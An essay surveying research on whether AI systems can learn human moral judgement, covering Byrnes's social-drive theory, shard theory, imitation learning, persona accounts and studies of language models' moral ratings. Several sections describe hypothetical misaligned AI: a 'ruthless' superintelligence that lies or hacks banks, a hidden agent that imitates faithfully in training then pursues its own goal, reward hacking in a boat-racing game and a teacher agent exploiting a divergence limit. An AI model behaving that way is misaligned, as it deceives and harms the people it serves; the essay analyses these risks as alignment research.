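This makes social drives in particular hard to explain. Suppose Maria's friend Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that Maria is stupid. It hurts, so some inborn circuit has presumably reacted. But Maria learned about Rita, politics and irony during her lifetime, so her genes cannot specify which of her neurons ended up representing them. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests a solution. When Maria sees a stranger take a punch in the stomach, the pattern in her cortex partly overlaps with the pattern for a punch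 in her own stomach, and so sends a weak "cringe" signal to the steering subsystem. The steering subsystem can use this signal to detect that somebody else is in pain, and evolution could attach almost any reaction to it, perhaps distress if the person is a friend or pleasure if they are a rival.

The parts of this picture have very different support:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus help to control hunger, parental care and fighting in rodents | Established by experiment |
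| Brains learn partly by reinforcement, with the chemical dopamine carrying much of the signal | Well supported, though the details are disputed |
| Over 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch | Byrnes's position, which not all neuroscientists share |
| One circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval | Byrnes's hypothesis; nobody has found the circuit |

Byrnes offers his account as a hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and in the comments on *Social drives 2* he describes the neurons that would mark other people as friends or enemies as "not yet known to science".

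### Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks a drive he calls Approval Reward contributes most to human morality. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* explains how it is supposed to work. For example, when Leo shows his grandmother a drawing and she looks at him with delight, he feels good even if she gives him nothing. If she frowned, he would feel bad. Later, just imagining what she would think gives him some of the same feeling. When he is alone with his sister's chocolate, he pictures his grandmother's face, and the idea of taking the chocolate feels bad before he has touched it.

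That would give Leo a reason not to steal in secret, which no punishment could do. An ordinary reward would not have the same effect. Byrnes imagines someone who presses a hidden reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He expects the robot to end up wanting to be noticed following the rules, rather than wanting to follow them.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the example of a large spider to explain why a brain would reward or punish a person for a thought. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, a frightened person would soon learn to stop the feeling by closing his eyes. It is much safer for the brain to react to the belief that a spider is near. Byrnes thinks social rewards work in the same way, so a person can enjoy a compliment an hour later, when she finally understands it.

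Byrnes distinguishes Approval Reward from Sympathy Reward, which makes people feel good when their friends are happy and bad when they suffer. The bad feeling goes away if the friend recovers, but also if the person stops thinking about him or decides that he is an enemy or that his problems are not serious. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes adds that a powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a heroin drip. He thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from behaving like this, because they want others to approve of how they help.

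Byrnes gives several reasons to think the desire for approval is inborn. Children crave approval very early, including when it gets them nothing else. Adults would rather hear that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. The desire seems to exist in every culture, yet it varies a lot between people in the same culture and is almost missing in some psychopaths. Byrnes argues that a habit learned only because it is useful would vary less. For example, nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails.

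These arguments are reasonable, but none is an experiment. A baby depends on adults for everything, so it could quickly learn that a smiling face means food and comfort, and it might extend that lesson to film stars. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, also proposes that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, helping to pass on norms. But approval could do this whether people are born wanting it or learn to want it.

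Byrnes also worries about whether Approval Reward would keep a very powerful machine honest. He writes that when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him. A machine that could be certain of never being caught might not picture this. But people sometimes try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, even though neither will walk in and catch them. He argues both sides at length and remains unsure.

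### What parents can change

If the rewards come from inside a child's head, his parents have less control over them than they may think. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes compares praise with the pleasure a child may take in defiant thoughts. The parents can praise him a few times a day, often without knowing what he was thinking, and he may not even want their praise. The pleasure comes at exactly the moment of the thought, and he might feel it 3,000 times a day, though that number is only an illustration.

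Byrnes also doubts that childhood lessons usually last. In his view, children learn what feels rewarding around their parents, then as adults learn what feels rewarding in their current lives. He cites heredity studies in which differences in ordinary parenting have little lasting effect on personality, and notes how quickly American adults changed their minds about gay marriage. He accepts that some things last, including accents and certain phobias. His view, if correct, weakens Alexander's suggestion that a child might settle on "never steal" at five and never reconsider it, because an adult who gets no inner reward from honesty would have many years to discover exceptions to the rule.

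The heredity studies mostly compare families within one culture, so they are less decisive than they look. If every family in a town teaches its children not to steal, a study of the town can't measure the effect of that teaching. Byrnes himself thinks upbringing matters a great deal across the full range of human circumstances.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthless machines

Byrnes draws a bleak conclusion for AI in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. The argument is about machines that learn as he thinks the brain does, and it runs roughly as follows:

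1. A machine that can found companies or invent new sciences does not do so by luck, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the machine imitates people, or it wants certain results and searches for whatever actions will bring them about.
3. Imitation cannot take a machine far beyond what people have already done.
4. So a superintelligence would have to search for results, and such a search is ruthless unless something restrains it.
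5. In people, social drives provide the restraint. Nobody knows how to write them into a program, and engineers don't need them to make the machine intelligent.
6. So the first such machines will probably be ruthless.

Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean that the machine would lie or steal whenever this helped, without caring who got hurt. It need not have a cruel aim. A machine that found a rising bank balance rewarding might at first do useful work for customers, then later find that hacking the bank was quicker. Byrnes thinks this kind of training also distorts well-meant rewards. For example, if trainers punish lying, the machine learns that getting caught lying is bad.

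Evidence supports the fourth step. Reinforcement learners are known to exploit whatever their makers forgot to rule out. When researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, it learned to keep circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. But that program had no concept of a race, and a machine that understood its makers would at least know that they had not meant this. Byrnes would answer that such a machine could know this and still not care, and research on psychopaths gives him some support.

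The fifth step is partly a prediction that engineers will leave social drives out of their machines. Byrnes separates the drives a learner needs to become intelligent, such as curiosity, from other human drives, such as sympathy and guilt. He argues that intelligence doesn't require the second group, citing sociopaths he has known, who were good at science and planning and could answer questions about ethics. A few acquaintances are weak evidence, but the clinical studies support the same conclusion. It is harder to say whether engineers would leave social drives out. They would have a strong commercial reason to look for something similar once their machines began committing crimes such as bank robbery, although Byrnes fears that it might be too late by then.

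The second and third steps are the most disputed. Byrnes exempts today's language models because they get most of their abilities by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless. A commenter asked why a machine could not also imitate the way people invent things, and so go beyond its data while keeping human restraint. Byrnes replied that models can copy what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the process of learning itself, at least not well enough to use it on a wholly new subject. If he is wrong about that, a superintelligence could exist that is not ruthless by default.

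### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner agree with Byrnes that the brain mostly learns from scratch and that inborn rewards train it. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), they argue that quite simple rewards could be enough to produce human values. On their view, evolution could make sugar taste good and pain feel bad but could not write "care about justice" into the genes, and people learn everything beyond such simple rewards.

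Pope and Turner's basic example is a baby who drinks some juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts led her to the juice. She becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it, and later to plan a way of getting it when she doesn't. They call what she has learned a shard, meaning a piece of learned decision-making that becomes active in situations like those that produced it. An adult has many shards, and her values are what they jointly push her to do.

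Pope and Turner use shard theory to explain a familiar moral inconsistency. Most people would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would donate the price of the suit to save a child abroad. Pope and Turner suggest that people were mostly rewarded for helping face to face, so a child they can see activates the relevant shards and a charity appeal does not. But Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would predict the same inconsistency, since it also depends on attention.

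Byrnes disagrees with Pope and Turner mainly about what sustains a learned value. Suppose Leo's mother always gives him a biscuit when he shares his toys, and he comes to like sharing. At 30 he no longer gets biscuits for it. Byrnes thinks that a desire fades if it stops predicting a reward, so if Leo still enjoys sharing, another drive must be rewarding it. Pope and Turner think that Leo now cares about sharing itself rather than the rewards, and that people tend to protect what they care about. A man who loves his family, for example, may refuse to try heroin although he knows how rewarding it would be. In real life, some learned values fade, as childhood enthusiasms do, and others last, as when people keep promises to the dead. Adults still have all their inborn drives, so it is very hard to tell whether a value survives without their support.

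The essay *The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory for treating people too much as blank slates, since studies of heredity find that differences in values are partly genetic. This finding is more compatible with shard theory than it seems. Genes could make one child enjoy company more than another, and the two would then learn different values from the same rewards. Genes can also affect values indirectly, since a small, weak child has more reason to fear fights. A commenter on the essay added that inborn rewards can change with age, as sex drive does at puberty, so shard theory can also explain genetic effects that appear late.

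If Pope and Turner are right, engineers might not need to copy every human drive to get something like human values. They would still have to choose the rewards and situations carefully, because both shape the "shards", the learned influences on decisions that make up values in their theory. A machine rewarded through user ratings would develop shards for pleasing users.

### What differences between cultures show

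Moral judgements vary too much between societies for moral rules to be entirely inborn. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked 322 people in ten societies to judge harmful acts that were either deliberate or accidental. Intention made a large difference to people's judgements in Los Angeles but very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. This variation is a problem for Mikhail's theory of moral grammar, which gives intention a central role.

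Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found more agreement when they gave trolley dilemmas to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, more people accepted diverting the trolley than accepted pushing a man in front of it, with the loop case in between, though overall acceptance varied. A nativist can compare this to language, where all children may start with the same basic grammar and then adjust it to what they hear. An empiricist can say that pushing somebody to his death resembles ordinary violence, which parents in all 42 countries forbid.

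We can't infer much about drives from either pattern, because the same drive can support opposite rules. If Byrnes is right about approval, a child may take pride in keeping slaves obedient if raised in a slaveholding society, or in helping them escape if raised by abolitionists. The same would presumably be true of a machine with Approval Reward, so giving it the drive would not determine which morality it learned.

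### The Soviet attempt to remake human nature

The Soviet failure to raise selfless citizens is a poor test of whether people are blank slates. Yudkowsky, who brought it up in his exchange with Alexander, called it a "facile answer".

The Soviet effort to teach selflessness had no comparison group, and nobody measured selflessness before and after. Most Soviet children still grew up with parents and grandparents who had their own ideas. The state praised sacrifice in school, but shortages meant that adults who took things from work and traded favours lived better than those who didn't. Someone who thinks morality is learned would expect children to notice this, so the outcome fits the view it was supposed to refute. Soviet psychology also did not treat people simply as collections of rewarded habits.

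Germany offers a better comparison, because it was split between two systems for four decades and then reunited. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification, East Germans were more likely than West Germans to think the state should look after people in need. They estimated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. The two populations had nearly the same genes, so the systems they lived under had evidently changed what people thought was fair. East Germans still put their own families first, but their government had never made most of them choose between family and other loyalties.

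## What a machine can learn from records of human behaviour

An imitation learner can learn about right and wrong only from records of what people have said and done. How much it can learn depends on what its training rewards and on how much of people's morality appears in those records.

### The imitation objective

To train an imitation learner, engineers collect situations and what a person did in each one. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. The learner gives every possible action a probability, and training makes a number called the loss as small as possible:

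loss = average of −log p(human action | situation)

The learner's loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what the person actually did. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss is infinite when p is 0, so the learner has to give some probability to anything that people sometimes do.

Seventy people in 100 excused the man who refused to lend his brother money for a wedding. A learner that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on this case. If it gives 0.9, its loss rises to 0.76, because it is penalised more for the 30 people who condemned him. No other probability does better than 0.7, so the imitation objective rewards matching the spread of human answers as well as the majority. Even a perfect learner has some loss, because people are partly unpredictable. Any loss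 beyond that measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the frequencies of human answers.

If the loss is near this minimum on new cases from the same sources, the learner must be nearly right about most common situations. But the loss is an average, so rare situations hardly affect it. Suppose everyone condemns a certain kind of betrayal, which makes up one case in a million, and the learner gives their verdict a probability of 0.01. This mistake adds 0.0000046 to the loss. Situations that never come up in the records add nothing, which is why no amount of ordinary punishment could distinguish between Leo's two rules about stealing.

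A low loss also guarantees less about what people never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator may give some probability to actions the people it imitates would never take. Suppose a hospital trains a learner on the work of nurses who would never falsify a patient's chart, and the learner gives a 1 per cent probability to falsifying one. This adds only about 0.01 to its loss on each chart. If the learner then acts by drawing at random from its own probabilities, it will falsify about one chart in 100.

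Such slips can add up. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. A learner that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its actions has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 actions without one. After its first false entry, it must work from a chart it has falsified, a situation that does not appear in the records of honest nurses.

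### What the records contain

Yudkowsky once wrote that his morality is physically written down in his own brain and nowhere else in the universe, and that the same is true of everybody else. His point was that an engineer can't work out human morality from physics or from the theory of intelligence, not that an act is right because somebody's brain approves of it. On his view, a machine has to get the information from human brains, though he allowed that a good enough reasoner might get it without a brain scanner, from the traces that brains leave, including people's writing.

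The disagreement is about how much records of human behaviour reveal about moral judgement. Someone who thinks they reveal enough can point out that people constantly discuss right and wrong, in advice columns, court judgments, novels and online family arguments. They give reasons, imagine variations on a case and tell each other what they have overlooked. A machine can compare thousands of accounts of similar quarrels, which nobody could do by examining her own conscience. Moral judgement is probably better documented than most human abilities, such as riding a bicycle, since people rarely write about how they balance.

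Writers also rarely mention what everyone takes for granted, and they like to appear better than they are. Records of choices can correct some of this. If a man writes that money means nothing to him and then sues his sister over a small debt, the lawsuit suggests otherwise. But choices are also ambiguous. A woman who leaves no tip may be stingy or short of money, or the waiter may have insulted her.

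It would also be hard to check a machine's conclusions. If it inferred that Maria was secretly relieved to see the piano go, and she denied it, she might be mistaken about her own feelings, or the machine might be wrong. Testers could compare its predictions with what she later did, but many private feelings never lead to any action.

Records of human behaviour probably contain most of what a learner needs to judge familiar cases as people do, and much about the reasons for those judgements, because people argue about their reasons. They also contain many descriptions of guilt and temptation. But a learner can predict what people write about guilt without being moved by it, as the next argument is meant to show.

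### The actress who stays sober

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* (If Anyone Builds It) compares a language model to an excellent actress who learns to predict all the drunks in a bar. She has to learn each of them individually, just as a language model has to predict particular writers rather than an average one. She may become very good at guessing what one of them, Alice, will say next, but she doesn't become drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because being drunk might make her confuse Alice with Carol.

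People sometimes predict an angry friend by becoming a little angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because the two have similar brains, so one can serve as a template for the other. A language model, they argue, starts out nothing like a human and has to learn to predict many different people from scratch. They also argue that good predictions of complicated events rarely come from simulating the event in detail, because a predictor usually has to consider several possible outcomes at once.

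As far as they knew, by late 2024 nobody had tried training an AI only on the kindest things people have said. They expect that such an AI would express beautiful sentiments that might make them cry, but that these would still be a performance with something unknown behind it.

The comparison with an actress is a good argument against inferring feelings directly from words, but it is less informative about what lies behind the performance. An actress had wishes of her own before she started performing, whereas a language model starts as random numbers, and pretraining changes it only in ways that improve its predictions. The model might acquire aims of its own in the process, but the comparison doesn't show that it would.

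The comparison also fits some abilities badly, as we saw with the program that does an accountant's sums. The optimist in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about AI, makes the same objection using modular arithmetic, the kind we use on a clock. Part of Maria's judgement is like arithmetic. She noticed that the piano was partly hers and that her brother could easily have phoned. A program that predicted her verdicts on many new family quarrels would have to detect such facts and combine them much as she does, but it could do that without feeling hurt.

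### Why predicting can be harder than generating

A model that predicts what a person writes may need abilities that the person lacks. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who wrote the page could choose 61 and 53 and multiply them to get 3,233. A model that reads from left to right sees 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder than multiplying and practically impossible for very large primes.

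Predicting a mistake is also harder than making one. A boy can write 7 × 8 = 54 by a simple slip, but someone who predicts that he will write 54 needs to know a lot about him, though she needn't be bad at multiplication herself. Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do.

Several commenters disputed that step. Predicting text perfectly is harder than being human, but no model predicts it perfectly. Nobody could perfectly predict the signals from their own eyes either, yet people see well enough to cross the road. It is not obvious that predicting text fairly well is harder than living a human life equally well. Yudkowsky accepted a milder reading, that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That is surely right, but it leaves open how a model will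 think.

For moral judgement, it may matter more that judging a case and predicting someone's judgement of it are different tasks. Someone who reads about the brother and the wedding only has to decide what she thinks of it. A model that predicts her reply first has to infer who she is, perhaps from her spelling or from what she wrote about her own brother. A very good model could condemn the man when predicting one reader and excuse him when predicting another, having learned many people's moralities without adopting any of them.

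### Making a person easier to predict

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that predicting a person can be harder than behaving like her. Suppose engineers had a program that wrote letters exactly as Maria does. Each run would produce one letter she might have written. To find the probability that her ninth word is "piano", given her first eight words, they could run it repeatedly, discard every letter that began differently, and count how many of the rest had "piano" as the ninth word. If each of the eight words had a one in ten chance of appearing, they would keep only about one run in 100 million.

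Training needs these probabilities because Maria wrote only one letter. If the learner wrote a different one, nobody could tell from that alone whether it was imitating her perfectly. So the learner has to solve a harder problem than writing like Maria. Wyeth agrees with Yudkowsky that something smarter than she is, with aims of its own, might develop inside the learner to solve it. Wyeth calls this the alien actress, but he is less sure that its aims would extend beyond making good predictions.

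He replies that the gap disappears for a deterministic agent, one that always does the same thing in the same state. If Maria were deterministic, engineers could run the program once and give its output a probability of 1. The learner would then gain nothing by being cleverer than a simulation of her.

People are not that predictable from the outside, so Wyeth suggests giving the learner detailed recordings of Maria's brain and body. At first, the recordings would run almost up to the moment she acts. The learner could then simply detect a choice she had already made, so the engineers would gradually give it older recordings. With a recording from ten minutes before she acts, it would have to predict how her thoughts would develop. Wyeth would also train the learner from scratch so that, if something went wrong, it would probably not start out much smarter than she is.

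The two halves of this plan conflict. Fresh recordings make Maria's behaviour nearly deterministic but teach the learner little about how she thinks. Using older recordings forces the learner to model her thinking, but it also leaves more of her behaviour to chance, which restores some of the advantage of being an actress. Wyeth hopes that by then the learner will already have settled into simulating her. He thinks the hardest part may be predicting the rest of the world. If her brother might phone during those ten minutes, the learner has to predict him as well, so the engineers would need a very carefully controlled environment.

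### Training on brain scans

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried something much simpler with real brain data in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow, from an earlier experiment. During the scans, people read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each act from 1 to 4. Some of the acts were deliberate and some were accidental.

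Karpov and colleagues worked with four fairly small language models, the largest with 864 million parameters. They trained some to classify acts as right or wrong using a standard set of examples called ETHICS, some to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions, and some to do both. Then they measured how well a model's internal activity could predict brain activity that they had held back. Their measure, BrainScore, is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation. Three of the models gave these average scores:

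| Model | Before the extra training | After training on ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

None of their methods improved the scores significantly, and the scans did not make the models more accurate on ETHICS. The models also predicted the other regions no better than the visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control. Even the correlations in the first column are therefore poor evidence that the models represent morality as brains do.

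The result is weak evidence against Wyeth's proposal. A scan of this kind averages over huge numbers of neurons and several seconds, while his learner would need something close to a live record of one person's thoughts. Karpov and colleagues think researchers need more data on moral reasoning, and cite work in which training a language model to summarise stories improved its match to brain activity.

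### Upload necessity

Wyeth has a further reason for wanting a learner that ends up simulating Maria. Upload sufficiency, his claim that an emulation would be loyal to its original, leaves open whether anything else could be. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* therefore adds two claims of necessity:

- Weak upload necessity: in practice, it is very difficult to build a smarter agent that is aligned with a typical person unless the agent is built, openly or in effect, around an emulation of her.
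- Strong upload necessity: it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

Suppose Maria has a household machine that starts out uncertain about what she wants and learns by watching her. It first learns that she likes her tea strong. Later it has to decide whether to tell her that her brother is ill, which depends on her pride, her memories and what she would think of the machine for keeping quiet. Wyeth expects the machine's model of Maria to grow into a full emulation of her as the decisions become more varied, though it could omit a few details, such as how she bends her wrist when flossing.

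He argues partly that people's values refer to themselves, so a machine can't serve those values without representing the person in detail. He also says he has never seen another convincing plan for alignment, though many clever people have looked for one. That is weak evidence, since nobody has made his plan work either. He knows of no conclusive mathematical argument on either side. He would like to see a theorem proving that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves, but even that wouldn't prove his claim, because a model can be much less detailed than an emulation. The London Underground map, for example, is a very useful model of the network although it gets most of the distances wrong.

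The obvious counterexamples are people who care about each other. Wyeth argues that parents aren't aligned with their children, because they shape the children's values to resemble their own. He treats close friendship as evidence for his view, since friends often imagine each other's thoughts. But Rita can be a loyal friend to Maria while frequently misjudging what Maria will say, and she can ask when she isn't sure. A machine could ask too, and would then need a less complete model of the person. Wyeth concedes that completely selfless altruists may be an exception, though he suspects that each would build a slightly different ideal world.

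Wyeth also considers a superintelligence locked in a box that only proves theorems, with a separate program to check each proof. The machine could be useful to Maria without knowing anything about her. He expects this to be a counterexample to the strong claim, but not an important one, because the machine might still escape and few tasks are as easy to check as a proof.

Even if he is right about loyalty, the claim applies only partly to moral judgement. A machine that had to act for Maria in everything might need nearly every detail of her mind, but one that only had to judge broken promises as most people do could ignore whatever is peculiar to her, including the piano. Upload necessity would matter most for a machine that had to match one person's verdicts on strange new cases, where any detail of that person's mind might change the verdict.

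### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the safety of imitation learning without requiring it to produce an emulation. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A machine that took over the world and then allowed human extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it will probably not do this.

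Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary. One is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might adopt the first and decide that the best way begins with seizing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all its data. They argue that even the most thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like a plan to conquer the world, and that a machine clever enough to carry out such a plan should be able to tell the difference.

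Another argument is that a model continuing a story about a superintelligent machine might follow the story to its end and really take over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to do that, so an accurate imitation of the author's writing would contain dramatic events but no plan that would work.

The most worrying possibility is a hidden agent inside the learner. It would imitate people perfectly during training, so that training wouldn't change it, and then pursue its own goal once people relied on it. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would come to believe it lived on Earth and its outputs had later effects, because its task requires only accurate predictions in the present. They also doubt that it would survive training, when its only job is to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. That job takes no intelligence,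 so further training should replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this second argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how engineers build the network.

The case assumes that engineers train the learner purely to imitate, without rewards for results, and that it goes on imitating well in situations unlike those in the records. The second assumption is harder to check. Nobody has ever had total power over humanity, so no record can show how a person would use it. Many rulers with much less power have used it badly, and a perfect imitation of one of them would do the same. Cohen and Hutter would probably reply that an imitator of ordinary people has no special ability to get that much power.

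Their argument also concerns only extinction. A learner that was safe in their sense could misjudge every broken promise it came across, as long as it did nothing drastic.

### Cohen's caution

Cohen and colleagues (2024) study what happens when engineers use rewards to train an imitator further. They say the leading language models of the time were made this way, with a penalty during post-training for straying too far from the original model's probabilities. The penalty is supposed to enforce the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do".

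The trouble starts because a careful imitator is unsure what Maria would do in new situations. For any hypothesis about how she behaves, there is a twin hypothesis on which she behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Her past behaviour fits both equally well, just as Leo's punishments fitted both of his rules. The twin is less probable only because it takes longer to state. If it needs 20 extra bits, its weight is 1/2²⁰ of the original's, or about one in a million. An imitator alone would hardly ever act on the twin, but an agent seeking reward can choose to act on it, and the penalty for doing so is small.

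More data helps surprisingly little. Each new record rules out some of the models that fit the earlier records, but simple events that have never happened before keep happening, as makers of self-driving cars have found. Cohen and colleagues prove that how far a system can safely depart from imitating people grows extremely slowly as the data grows. Their proof is about an ideal reasoner that no computer could implement, so they also ran an experiment.

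In one experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the language model Mixtral. The agent earned reward when a program rated the student's replies as positive, and there was a fixed limit on how far, in total, it could depart from Mixtral's own predictions. With the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. When GPT-3.5 compared these conversations with ones in which plain Mixtral played the teacher, it preferred those with plain Mixtral 89 per cent of the time. Very few human teachers would respond with silence to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you".

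Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose there are two models, which put the probability that Maria will forgive her brother at 0.7 and 0.5. The imitator forgives with probability 0.5 and does not forgive with probability 0.3. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks a human for help. If any plausible model gives stealing a probability of zero, the imitator will never steal. Nobody yet knows how to compute this for a realistic learner, so the method is untested.

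All of this is consistent with Cohen's paper with Hutter, which concerns imitation alone. But it means their reassurance doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot whose developers also trained it for reward.

### Characters in the training data

Marks and colleagues are more hopeful about what further training does. In their persona account, a model learns to portray many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects one of them. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quoted an earlier version of this idea by the pseudonymous writer janus, who called such models simulators because repeatedly sampling from their predictions produces an imagined course of events.

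On this account, the network may not be the character it imitates, just as an actress playing a drunk is not drunk, but the character still matters a great deal. If a company's software agent chooses each step by continuing the story of an honest assistant, it will usually take honest steps. Imitation might then guide the agent's behaviour as a motive would, whether or not the agent feels anything.

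Some of the evidence comes from training that changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, which accepts the persona account as roughly true before criticising it, mentions a model that answered unrelated questions in Victorian prose after researchers trained it on archaic bird names. If the model had learned only a rule about birds, it should have kept answering those questions in modern prose. The change makes sense if the old names made the model more likely to portray somebody from the 1850s. The experiments with insecure code that Marks and colleagues describe fit the same pattern.

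In ordinary post-training, a modest number of examples of helpful behaviour can make a model helpful in many situations the examples didn't cover, as one would expect if they pointed to a kind of person the model could already portray. Post-training also makes models worse at creative writing, perhaps because they become less able to portray other characters. If so, it may also make their answers less representative of the range of human opinion.

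These observations show that a model's traits tend to change together, in groups that make sense to us. They don't prove that a single character controls everything the model does, because traits that often appear together in human writing could become linked in a network even if it contained nothing as unified as a character.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* mainly warns that, with enough reward training, the methods that earn reward might gradually replace those a model learned from human writing. Its example is a robot that wants to make coffee when a baby is in the way. A friendly character would not think of kicking the baby aside, or would reject the idea if it came up. But reward training strengthens whatever led to the right answer to a maths or programming problem, whether or not a decent person would reason that way. The essay adds that no human text was written by a kind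 superintelligence, so a model that became one would have to work out for itself how such a character behaves, and might reach a different answer from a person.

One commenter replied that a model would not suddenly notice it was superintelligent and start guessing how to behave, because the motives strengthened throughout training would mostly persist. He was more worried that developers might reward a character that only makes a show of virtue and would stop once it had enough power. Another commenter pointed out that people who raised their own intelligence would have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either.

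How much reward training a model can undergo before its character changes has to be measured, and the essay offers only an argument. But the persona account itself gives a reason for concern. If writing insecure code can make a model portray someone malicious, then rewarding it for passing tests by cheating could make it portray a cheat, who may be dishonest about other things as well.

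## How closely language models match human moral judgements

Psychologists and computer scientists have compared language models' moral judgements with people's since about 2023, and the early results showed close agreement. That year, Danica Dillion and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate the acts in 464 short scenarios from published experiments, which ranged from yelling at a waiter to badly harming someone. The correlation between the model's ratings and those of the people in the experiments was 0.95. Later studies used more demanding tests and found weaker agreement.

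### Verdicts when the wording changes

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that Dillion's scenarios were too similar to text the models had learned from. They changed the meaning of 30 scenarios while keeping most of the words the same. For example, in a scenario where somebody cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him, they changed "shame" to "shave".

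The researchers recruited 400 Americans and excluded those who failed an attention check. The remaining 374 rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models each rated both versions ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Meta's Llama-3.1 that other researchers trained further on about 10 million answers from 160 psychology experiments to respond as human participants do.

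| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, altered scenarios | Average change in rating after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

In one pair of scenarios, someone campaigns to release prisoners. People rated the campaign 2.6 on average when the prisoners had been wrongfully convicted and −1.35 when they had been rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81.

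A high correlation can easily hide a mistake like this. People approved of 16 of the 30 original scenarios and condemned 14, with none in between. A crude program that gave +4 to every act in the first group and −4 to every act in the second would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings, as high as the best real model's, even though it would rate a small kindness the same as a heroic one. If the wrongfully convicted prisoners were replaced with rightfully convicted ones and the program still gave +4, that rating would be off by more than five points on a scale from −4 to +4, yet the correlation across the 30 scenarios would fall only to 0.95.

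Some of the altered scenarios are very odd. One involves closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and another a man who stops his wife from meeting aliens. People and models were both told that strange wording was deliberate. The scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners isn't strange, but people's ratings of it were more spread out than for almost any other scenario, perhaps because some of them think prison sentences are too long.

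Some models responded to the changes more than others. GPT-4o-mini rated setting traps for rats less negatively than setting them for stray cats (−1.59 against −3.96), although people rated the rat traps slightly positively. The ratings of Llama-3.1 and Centaur moved more than half as far as people's did. All four models are old, and GPT-4o-mini was small even when it was new, so the study can't show how often a current model would misjudge the prisoner example. It does show that a correlation on familiar scenarios would not reveal the problem.

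### The spread of verdicts

A model that matches people's average judgement may still fail to reproduce their disagreement. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. How well the models matched people varied by experiment, and GPT-4 came closest overall. Where people showed an effect, the models tended to exaggerate it, partly because their answers varied less. The researchers had already raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because its answers varied so little at the default.

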